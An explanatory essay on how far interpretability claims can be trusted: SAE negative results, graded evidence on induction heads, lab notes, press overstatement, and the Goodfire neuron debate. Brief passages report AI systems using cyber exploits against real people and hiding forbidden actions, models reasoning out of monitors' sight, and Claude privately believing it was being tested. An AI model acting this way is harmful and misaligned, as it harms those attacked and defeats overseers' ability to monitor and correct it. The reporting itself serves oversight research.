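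In the same discussion, a member of the team replied to Marks that the size of the gap mattered. A close second would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the SAE had missed the right concepts. Another commenter proposed a test that would better separate the two views. If the SAE has found a concept that the model uses but that differs slightly from the human label "harmful", its items should predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse, better than they predict the label. This would be a fairer test of a claim about the model, but none of the studies here ran it on refusal.

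### Where negative results appear

DeepMind's team published its result as a collection of informal notes that it "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper". The forum LessWrong still featured the notes, and an editor praised them for reporting a negative result. Anthropic similarly publishes small findings of any kind in its *Circuits Updates*, and asks readers to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting.

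Two leading machine learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, have accepted negative results about SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues published theirs at ICML in 2025, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is in the ICML programme for 2026. The work by Leask's and Heap's teams appeared at ICLR.

These are large studies of a popular method, though, and they came late. In early 2025, Kantamneni's team knew of only two earlier papers reporting that SAEs had failed to help on a practical task. One commenter on the DeepMind post recalled that in 2023 they had compared probes with other ways of finding directions. The probes classified well, but their directions did not work for steering. The comparison appeared only as a figure in a paper on representation engineering, and the commenter thought in hindsight that a separate paper might have helped.

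A smaller failure, such as one feature whose label fails on French text, is even less likely to get its own paper. A reader would need to count these smaller failures to know how often a claim like "this feature represents living rooms" is right.

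## How large laboratories state their confidence

Interpretability papers rarely record how confident the researchers were in their claims, so a count of failed claims usually can't show whether they were overconfident. One exception is Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which grades the evidence for one hypothesis separately for two versions of the claim and three classes of model. Later experiments allow a partial check of those grades.

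### Induction heads

Language models predict the end of a long text better than the beginning because they can use the earlier text. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it involves no change to the model's weights. Olsson's team measured it by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. In trained models, the loss was about 0.4 lower at the 500th token, so the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability there.

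An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, the head makes "Dursley" a more likely continuation. In small models this takes two heads in different layers. The first adds information about the previous token to each token's activations, so the activations at "Dursley" record that "Mrs" came before it. At the new "Mrs", the second head attends to the token with that record and copies it.

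Olsson and colleagues identified these heads by giving models a random string of tokens twice, since almost nothing except copying helps to predict the second copy. They proposed a much broader hypothesis, that the same heads also match things that are merely similar, such as a word and its translation, and account for most in-context learning in models of every size.

### The grades and where they came from

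| Claim about in-context learning | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, Causal | Strong, Causal | Medium, Correlational & Mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, Causal | Medium, Causal | Medium, Correlational |

The paper grades each of its six arguments and enters the strongest grade for each cell in this summary. Mechanistic Validity's weakest-link rule uses the weakest grade instead, but the strongest grade suits this hypothesis better because the arguments separately support the same claim.

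The "Strong, Causal" grades come from ablation. The team removed attention heads one at a time from models with one to six layers, more than 50,000 ablations in all. In models with attention layers only, nearly all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. In small models that also had MLP layers, the ablations clearly showed that induction heads contributed some of it, but the team called the evidence that they contributed the majority "only suggestive" and graded it "Medium".

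The team had no ablations for the large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. A larger model has more heads to remove, and testing each removal takes more computation, so the team estimated that a model 1,000 times larger needs about 10,000 times the computation.

The evidence for large models was mainly that two changes happened at the same time. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the in-context learning score jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form the two-head circuit, had no such jump. But Olsson's team said the most compelling alternative explanation for large models was that other kinds of head might also have formed in that window.

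"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also describes an attempt to change when in-context learning jumps during training. The researchers altered the architecture so that a head could look up a token partly by the token before it, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The paper grades this evidence "Medium" for small models and only "Weak" for large ones, because a large model could also rely on other mechanisms.

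"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also gives examples of individual attention heads in its largest models. One head in a 40-layer model copied random strings and also tracked words across English, French and German versions of a text. Another put about 65 percent of its attention on the correct earlier examples in an invented classification task. The paper grades these examples as "Plausibility" evidence and the extrapolation from small models to large ones as "Analogy".

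The ablation scores need careful interpretation even where the grade is "Strong". Individually removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score. The team's explanation is that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context, so damaging its general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute. A model can therefore score higher on this measure even as its predictions get worse. Removing heads one at a time can also miss functions that several heads share, as it did with the backup heads in the name circuit.

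The paper's prose is sometimes less precise than its table. In its discussion of safety, the paper suggests that induction heads are the primary mechanism "at least in small models", which drops the distinction between models with and without MLP layers.

### A test on twelve models

Many researchers use "in-context learning" in a narrower sense, to mean a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", the model should continue with "slow". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested 12 open models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, to find which heads this few-shot ability depends on.

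Researchers compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If this made the right answer more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

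Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the difference grew with the size of the model. But a typical function-vector head also scored higher on induction than 90 to 95 percent of the heads in its model, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations, each time sparing the top 2 percent of heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it a lot.

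This control can't show which function matters in a head that performs both, but few of the top heads did. The two top groups had no overlap in seven of the models and 5 to 15 percent overlap in the others.

On the measure that Olsson's team had used, the result was reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads damaged the score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two measures capture different abilities, and that this explains much of the apparent contradiction with the earlier work.

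In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested what Olsson's older measure picks up. They trained one model with a billion parameters normally and another with no training signal from tokens it could have predicted by copying, about 32 percent of the total. The second model was 66 percent less accurate at repeating random strings, and its score on that measure never made the sudden jump. It could still learn tasks from examples. On 34 tasks that call for new answers, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5 percent, compared with 20.6 for the normal model. When the team kept the right answer out of the examples, it averaged 22.1 percent, compared with 15.1 for the normal model.

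So the jump in 2022 was largely a jump in copying. The experiment doesn't show that models can do without induction heads, because the second model still developed some, though fewer and weaker ones. The main results also come from a single training run of each kind.

### How the grades held up

Later evidence supports the claim that induction heads contribute something in large models, but counts against the claim that they contribute the majority, at least for few-shot learning. The majority claim remains open for the measure Olsson's team used. On that measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads, but Yin and Steinhardt didn't test whether induction heads account for more than half of the score. The majority claim was one of those with only correlational evidence, so the grades gave readers good reason to doubt it.

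Besides giving an overall grade, Olsson and colleagues warned more specifically in the text that their case was stronger for when induction heads form than for the end of training, because a lot could change in between. In the models Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads.

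The results for small models with MLP layers are less consistent. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models, removing induction heads changed Olsson's measure no more than removing random heads, which seems to conflict with a grade of "Strong, Causal". The sparing rule may be partly responsible, since the smallest model has only 48 heads, so its top 2 percent is a single head.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a simpler test that removed only the top induction head from small open models and measured how well they completed copied sequences. In three models with 125 to 410 million parameters, this hurt performance clearly more than removing random heads did, but the effect was weak in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer hurt performance as much or more. These results fit "some" better than "majority".

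None of these later experiments covers attention-only models, so the table's boldest grade, "Strong, Causal" for a majority, has not had a comparable test. The six cells also share a measure and a research team, so they aren't six independent observations. Because "Medium" has no stated probability, one "Medium" claim that held up poorly can't show that the team was overconfident.

A larger gap is that the table grades the evidence that induction heads raise a particular score, but not the assumption that this score tracks what most readers mean by in-context learning. Olsson's team stated that assumption openly, saying that overall loss correlates on average with performance on specific tasks. GRADE would count the score as indirect evidence about few-shot learning. A third row for this assumption might have prevented much of the later confusion.

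"Large models" may also be too broad a class. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared ordinary models with two kinds that reuse their layers. One kind starts shallow and duplicates layers during training, and the other runs the same layers several times on each input. Removing induction heads hurt both kinds more than it hurt ordinary models, both on few-shot tasks and in predicting later tokens. A confidence grade for models of a certain size could therefore depend on how they were built.

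The definition of "induction head" also matters. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe heads that copy whole words or concepts, working in parallel with heads that copy single tokens. When they removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. The researchers argue that the concept-copying heads may matter more for in-context learning in general. If so, Olsson's team was partly right that something like fuzzy copying is important, but often wrong about which heads do it.

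### Citations without the grades

Later papers omit most of these distinctions when they summarize the results. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites the Anthropic study as showing that ablating induction heads "wipes out most in-context learning". That is a fair summary for small attention-only models, but the study reported no ablations for large models.

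Critics also simplify the 2022 study. Yin and Steinhardt describe it as a study of attention-only models with one to three layers, but it covered 34 models, many with MLP layers and the largest with 40 layers. They also cite it as a source for the view that induction heads are the key to few-shot learning, although Olsson's team had explicitly chosen the other definition of in-context learning.

*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had spent six months at Redwood Research, attributes another misreading to the term "induction head". Anthropic first defined induction heads by their mechanism in two-layer models, and later by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head in a large model can meet the second definition without using the first mechanism. The researcher had met many people who believed that the mechanism in large models had been worked out,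 which neither Anthropic paper claims. A head that copies random tokens may do something different on ordinary text. Two of the name movers in GPT-2 Small, for example, also meet the behavioural definition of an induction head.

### Remarks at a lab meeting

Most statements of confidence from large laboratories are much less specific than Olsson's table. Anthropic, for example, asks readers of its *Circuits Updates* to treat the results like remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". It used this wording in August 2025 and repeated it unchanged in 2026. Because this is a standing notice, readers can't use it to tell which results in an issue are firmer than others.

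The notes can be more informative than the notice. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a test of its sparse autoencoder for whole turns of a conversation. A language model had to pick out a turn from ten candidates using only a list of the features active in that turn. It succeeded 74 percent of the time with the new method and 95 percent with the ordinary one. When it judged which list described the whole turn better, it preferred the new method's 77 percent of the time. Readers can conclude from these results that the ordinary method is the better choice for finding a specific phrase, which they could not have learned from a label such as "promising".

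The notice can also lead readers to trust a result too little. In October 2026, Anthropic published a correction of sorts to its Jacobian lens, a tool from a recent full paper that reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. The tool averages measurements from many positions in a text, and some positions were noisy enough to corrupt the average. The new version mostly discards them, and it did better across the team's evaluations. A reader who trusts papers and discounts lab-meeting remarks would keep using the noisier tool.

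Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind introduced an early batch of its interpretability notes as ideas from a colleague, not as work it would stake its reputation on. It went further than Anthropic by saying that it had tried to state its confidence in individual results where possible. In one note, DeepMind tested "ghost grads", an Anthropic technique for reviving dictionary items that never become active, and found that it did worse than resetting those items. A modified version was competitive, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch, while allowing that further improvement was possible.

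In the same introduction, the team warns that it expects "to be wrong about at least some of the things in here". The warning is honest but gives little information about any one result. Ten independent results, each 90 percent likely to be right, would have a 65 percent chance of including at least one error.

Researchers who write informal notes could keep the format and still put a rough probability on each main claim. A statement such as "We are 70 percent confident that this will hold on a larger model" takes one line, and someone could check it a year later.

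### Papers, announcements and headlines

In March 2025 Anthropic announced a method for tracing the steps inside Claude as it answers a prompt. Fortune (2025) opened its story by reporting that the company's researchers "say they have made a fundamental breakthrough" in understanding exactly how large language models work. In its announcement, Anthropic called the findings "significant progress" towards understanding AI systems. The stronger phrase may have come from an interview, so the reporter may not have introduced it.

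The announcement used the word "breakthrough" but also stated the method's limits. Even on short, simple prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation Claude performs, which rules out a completeness claim about any of the prompts studied. Some of the mechanisms it displays may be artefacts of the tool, so even a causal claim needs a separate test on Claude itself. A person also needs a few hours to understand the circuits, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

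The headline of Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) overstates the result by leaving out a qualification in the story's first sentence, which says the researchers had mapped "portions" of the model's "mind". Some of the excitement came from Anthropic, which Axios quotes as calling the work the "first ever detailed look" inside a modern production model.

Wording can also shift within a single abstract. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately. They state that nothing in this process explicitly rewards descriptions for being faithful or even interpretable.

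Suppose the first copy writes "the user is a nurse" whenever the activation concerns hospitals, and the second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from that phrase. The reconstruction would be excellent even though the description was false. Both copies start out as ordinary language models, so they are more likely to use words in their usual senses, but training doesn't guarantee it.

In the abstract, the team accordingly writes that the descriptions "read as plausible interpretations" of what is inside the model. Two sentences later, it writes that the method revealed cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that someone was testing it. This claim is much stronger, and the descriptions alone couldn't support it. The team also checked its case studies with other methods, such as varying the prompt. It gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately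 misaligned, and those agents did better than agents without it. This test is better evidence than plausibility because it has a known answer.

Anthropic's announcement of the same method was bolder in tone. It said that SAEs "don't speak for themselves", which suggests that the new descriptions need no interpretation. A plain English description is easier to read than a list of features, but it needs at least as much checking, because readers can't tell from a fluent sentence which words the evidence supports.

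### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Olsson's team wrote in 2022 that its ultimate goal was to reverse-engineer frontier language models. That goal is no longer Anthropic's main focus. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's historical agenda as "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey writes that priorities have "shifted substantially" over the past year towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

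Several of the reasons are about urgency. Developers have relied on reading what models write as they reason, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey notes that OpenAI has reported that monitors are less able to follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Claude and other systems have also used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Someone has to investigate those incidents and explain them to the public.

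DeepMind's team had announced a similar change of plan a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two of the field's leading teams no longer plan their work around fully understanding models, a goal that had given outsiders a reason to expect that interpretability would one day show a model to be safe. These changes do not refute any particular finding, and the laboratories may still think the goal is achievable.

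Caution was warranted even for claims about the smallest models. Olsson and colleagues described Anthropic's earlier work as a "near-complete account" of models with one or two attention layers. In a comment published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a test on similar two-layer models, in which his team replaced an induction head's attention pattern with a simple rule that attends to the first token and to exact matches. This recovered about 65 percent of the performance that the model loses without the head, and adding a rule for longer matches recovered another 10 percent. The simple account was therefore mostly right about this head, but about a quarter of the head's contribution remained unexplained even with the added rule.

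The newer questions are narrower. Lindsey says that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which part of the situation caused its decision. An answer is a causal claim about one episode, so researchers can test it by rerunning the episode without the suspected influence. The answer can be right even if they don't understand most of the model.

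## How a startup presented a far-reaching claim

Two leading laboratories were turning away from full understanding as a goal when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that it was closer than most of the field believed. Cammarata is a researcher at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools. The essay appeared on October 15 and started a wide debate within days. It is labeled "informal research essay" and "working hypothesis" at the top. Its claims range from a new reading of one neuron to a statement about the largest language models, and the evidence for them varies greatly.

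### The view the essay rejects

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in the 2014 image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. On this view, a network that has too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones, which does little harm as long as the concepts rarely occur together. If so, the grouping of concepts in a neuron is almost arbitrary, and researchers need a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a similar tool to separate them.

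Cammarata helped establish this view. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, and they presented it as an example of superposition. He now thinks they misread it. He proposes instead that a neuron spreads during training from one thing to related things, as a branch grows side branches, and he calls this recursive generalization. For example, one language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

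The two views differ on whether the things that share a neuron are related, and people are very good at finding relations. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, illustrates such relations with a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and spreads to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli could instead link them through the cabbage family, which is also plausible, but the network may never have used that link.

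Watching a neuron during training is a better test, because the links should appear in the right order. Cammarata reports that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. Another control would be to mix texts that activate two different neurons and ask the same raters whether the texts are related. If raters found a connection in 60 percent of these random mixtures, finding one in 90 percent of real neurons would be much less impressive.

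### From one neuron to trillions of parameters

A grader might call a claim "high" if it has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a check by another team, "medium" at about 70 percent, and "low" below 50 percent.

Under the new reading, the car-and-cat neuron detects V shapes. Earlier researchers had used an algorithm to generate the images that activated the neuron most strongly. According to 高, those images picked up stray whiskers and fur because the training photographs included so many animals. Cammarata's team constrained the algorithm to follow the activations that real images produce, and also looked for images that suppress the neuron. Fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat activated it, while round shapes suppressed it.

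This claim deserves a medium grade. The V-shape interpretation correctly predicts the neuron's responses to things that are neither cats nor cars, and anyone can test it further on the same network with plain drawings of a V or photographs of round-faced cats. One neuron is not enough evidence to tell how often researchers have made this mistake, but this neuron was a leading example of the older view.

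For the dog neurons, the team used AI agents to trace signals through the circuit and ablate parts of it. The team concluded that the neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, as dogs and cars do in many photographs. That is also a medium claim. Cammarata adds that nothing later in the network recovers the car from the combination. This is harder to establish, because it requires ruling out every later part that might do so.

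The paper also describes a stress test in which the team cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Superposition seems to predict that each of the ten neurons would respond to a jumble of unrelated things, but each one covered a broad, coherent category. One took over from ten detectors for curves at different angles. The test is informative because it could have gone the other way. However, superposition is supposed to work best for concepts that rarely occur together, and curves are in nearly every photograph. Shrinking a layer that handles rarer things, such as dog breeds, would be a tougher test.

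The most quoted number is for the last layer of InceptionV1, where Cammarata found 99 to 100 percent of neurons "easily interpretable" after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Almost none were easy to interpret in the original network. He names no raters or scoring rules when he presents the figure, and the judgment seems to be largely his own team's. He says the improved network is the first non-trivial one he feels he mostly understands. By contrast, when Bricken's team studied a small language model in 2023, a person scored its neurons on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0.

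Cammarata has put the improved network online, so readers can browse the neurons and judge for themselves. He also reports that retraining the original architecture still produces messy deep layers, so better tools can't fully explain the improvement. The claim that the layer became much easier to interpret deserves medium confidence or better. Confidence in the exact figure should be low, since a second rater with a stricter idea of "easily" could get 85 percent without disagreeing about any of the images.

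For language models, the main figures come from what Cammarata calls "preliminary audits" of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The team estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Counting poles gives a higher score than counting neurons. If each pole independently had a 90 percent chance of having one job, only 81 percent of neurons would have one job at each pole, and for many of those the two jobs would differ.

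In a footnote, Cammarata explains that the number depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". The auditing tool also made mistakes because it considered only the text before a word. For example, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs when it was often detecting that "boat" came next. He writes that when the team examines such "unrelated jobs" closely, it almost always finds this kind of explanation. That is reassuring about those neurons, but the team would need to examine the neurons that passed just as closely, because rechecking only the failures can only raise the score.

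The summary line makes the most far-reaching claim, that "we can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters". The support for the largest models is one sentence saying that results were similar in models such as Kimi K3, with more detail to follow in a companion paper. "Understand" is also stronger than "has one main job". The claim may well be true, but the evidence given supports only low confidence in it, because an outside reader has almost nothing to check.

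### What the companion study tested

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on November 10. Cammarata is one of its five authors. The study examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, far fewer than trillions. The model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router picks a few groups for each token.

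The team first tested how many of these neurons matter at any one time. On each run through the model, they ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. A different set of neurons is strongest on each token, so neurons ablated on one token can matter on another. The 2.9 percent is also an average. If the whole increase fell on one in 20 otherwise typical tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by 58 percent. The result still supports studying neurons, because it means researchers can concentrate on strong activations.

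AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. A separate model used the descriptions in three tests.

| Test | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text | Whether the description can separate similar passages |
| Predict the neuron's activation token by token, then use the predictions in place of the real values | Recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron | How well the description works for weak activations |
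| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of text | Whether other kinds of text activate it too |

The first test is easier than it sounds. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 passage in 100, and its description is right 95 percent of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. In 10,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16 percent of the flagged passages would be right. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, a vague description such as "American places" could also do well against random text.

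The second test is the strongest, because it checks whether a description captures what the neuron does for the model. The 73 percent figure applies only to strong activations, and it is a share of the damage the team counted as restorable, not of all the damage. The third test is also good evidence, since the agents had to produce something new. Inventing a clever explanation for a random list of examples would not be enough to pass either test.

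Tigges and colleagues word their conclusions more carefully than the essay's title suggests. They write that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic", and that their results don't imply that every neuron has only one meaning. They claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions, which a short description can capture. That claim deserves a medium confidence grade for the one model they studied.

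### The labels and the headlines

The same finding looks quite different depending on where someone meets it.

| Where | Wording |
|---|---|
| Footnote in the essay | A single score is "a broad pointer", and not something precise |
| Opening of the essay | "Preliminary audits" suggest that "roughly 90%" of poles have one main job |
| Summary line | "We can now understand most neurons" |
| Title | "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" |
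| Headline by 高 | AI is not a black box, and 99% of neurons are clearly visible |

高's headline omitted that the 99 percent came from one layer of a vision model. Landymore's *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (2026) introduced the essay as arguing that "we can precisely map" how AI models think. Other coverage conveyed more of the uncertainty. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) put an objection from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind directly under the headline. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *前OpenAI研究員發文震動AI界 主張神經網路可解釋性* (2026) that the essay was a working hypothesis, had not been peer-reviewed, and dealt mainly with vision models.

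Some readers did see the label, but mostly in the body of an article. Nobody seems to have measured what readers concluded. A label at the top would be a weak guide even for someone who remembered it, because it applies equally to the V-shaped neuron and the trillion-parameter models. Olsson's team avoided this problem in 2022 by grading each version of its claim separately.

Another problem with the summary line is that Cammarata hedges only the forecast in its second half, writing that the outlook for the field "may be" far better than researchers thought. A careful reader would reasonably take the unhedged finding as settled. "Most neurons we checked in one 32-billion-parameter model seem to have one main job" would have been less exciting, but about as strong a claim as the evidence allowed.

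### Supporters and critics

Some of the praise was as bold as the title. 高 quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, as calling the essay an important moment in the history of science. 商傳媒 reports that Adam Majmudar, also at OpenAI, called it the most optimistic finding in years.

The news digest *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes several less enthusiastic responses collected by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier. His description is close to the essay's label, "working hypothesis", and fits that label better than the title does. The companion study has since added evidence that goes beyond a hunch.

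Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models, and he thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His estimate and Goodfire's 90 percent do not necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. Similarly, a visitor could learn the job title of everyone at a bank without knowing why the bank refused a particular loan. It is also unclear what Hilton's 0.01 percent is a percentage of.

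Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. His reason, 商傳媒 reports, was that approximating what each neuron does isn't the same as understanding the network. This is the most important objection because, if it is right, the claim in the title doesn't follow even from correct findings about neurons. Neurons are also only part of a language model. A perfect description of every neuron in GPT-2 Small would not explain any of the 26 attention heads in the circuit it uses to pick a name.

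Cammarata has accepted part of this criticism. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, he acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far, that the good news has limits, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. That last question was worth raising in the summary line because it is close to the center of the dispute over superposition.

Some support came from outside Goodfire, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

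One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Two auditors could honestly disagree about whether the neuron has one function or two, because its inputs are unrelated but its output is the same. Judging neurons by their output also favors finding a single function, because each neuron always adds the same vector, in varying amounts, whatever activates it.

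In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models through neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. These results support a modest version of Goodfire's position, that neurons are a readable tool that needs no extra training.

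In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026), a friendly critic, asked which texts the findings rest on and suggested trying the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Unusual inputs matter most for safety, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail on them. The critic also proposed that an explanation should, at minimum, predict a model's behavior better than just reading the prompt does.

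### Goodfire's commercial interests

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire sells a research agent for $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. A company like this gains if people believe neural networks are readable.

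The startup's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make them less likely to be correct. It can affect which results the company publishes and what title it gives them, but not how InceptionV1 responds to a photograph of a fox. Critics can have interests too. Nanda's team had already given up on fully reverse-engineering models, and someone else's success would make that decision look worse.

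Goodfire's earlier publicity promoted the opposite approach. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a page about an interview with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, advertises "breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders". If Cammarata is right, there was much less superposition to resolve. Goodfire deserves credit for publishing an essay that undercuts its own earlier approach, but the word "breakthrough" evidently wasn't a reliable sign that the earlier account was correct.

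Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, is more measured than the essay's title. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he expects no single tool to dominate. He considers the layers that contain neurons already fairly tractable, but expects researchers to need different tools for attention and for the residual stream.

### Claims that outsiders can check

Some of Goodfire's product claims are easier to assess than its scientific ones. In the AI Engineer talk *Why you should care about AI interpretability* (2025), Goodfire researcher Mark Bissell described detecting personal data in several languages for the Japanese company Rakuten. He contrasted using a model's internals directly with the more expensive option of having another language model check the text. Rakuten can measure how many names and addresses the detector misses, how often it raises a false alarm and what it costs.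 If the results are good, Rakuten doesn't need to know whether the detector relies on neurons, SAE features or something else.

The pruning result is the closest scientific equivalent, because Tigges's team specified the model, what they removed and how much the loss rose. Eighteen days later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compared 23 open models. One of its findings concerns Goodfire's own model, which also has a "shared expert", a group of always-on neurons that Goodfire had left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted this group too, the share of active neurons that Goodfire's rule kept rose from about 8 percent to 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share to 12 percent for the same rise in loss.

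So the original figure was accurate for the neurons it covered but too favorable as a description of the whole model. Models without experts needed a larger share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has so many more. A researcher explaining a single token would have more neurons to examine in the larger model, even though they are a smaller share of the total.

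inneratom-ai's title goes beyond its evidence too. The post tests how many neurons a model needs, which leaves open whether people can understand them. The group plans a labeling study to test Cammarata's 90 percent figure directly. Its result will be easier to interpret if the group publishes its cutoff for weak activations and its definition of "one job" before anyone starts labeling.

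## When interpretability is used as assurance

Assurance is evidence that a research team offers outsiders, such as regulators, as a reason to believe that a system is safe. Its value depends on both the finding and how outsiders interpret it. A regulator who reads that a developer looked inside a model and found no sign of deception has no error count to check, unlike Rakuten, which can count the names its detector misses. The regulator must therefore decide how far to trust the developer.

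### How explanations affect the people who read them

Most experiments on this question have used explanations much simpler than a circuit. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. They studied models simple enough to plot and SHAP, which scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. The data scientists over-trusted and misused these tools, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

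An explanation can do harm without raising trust in a model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the formula didn't follow the model any more closely, but they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

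Explanations in words seem to affect reliance more directly. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation when it came with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation was right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues saw the same pattern with a language model's answers in a 308-person experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). But participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the model gave sources.

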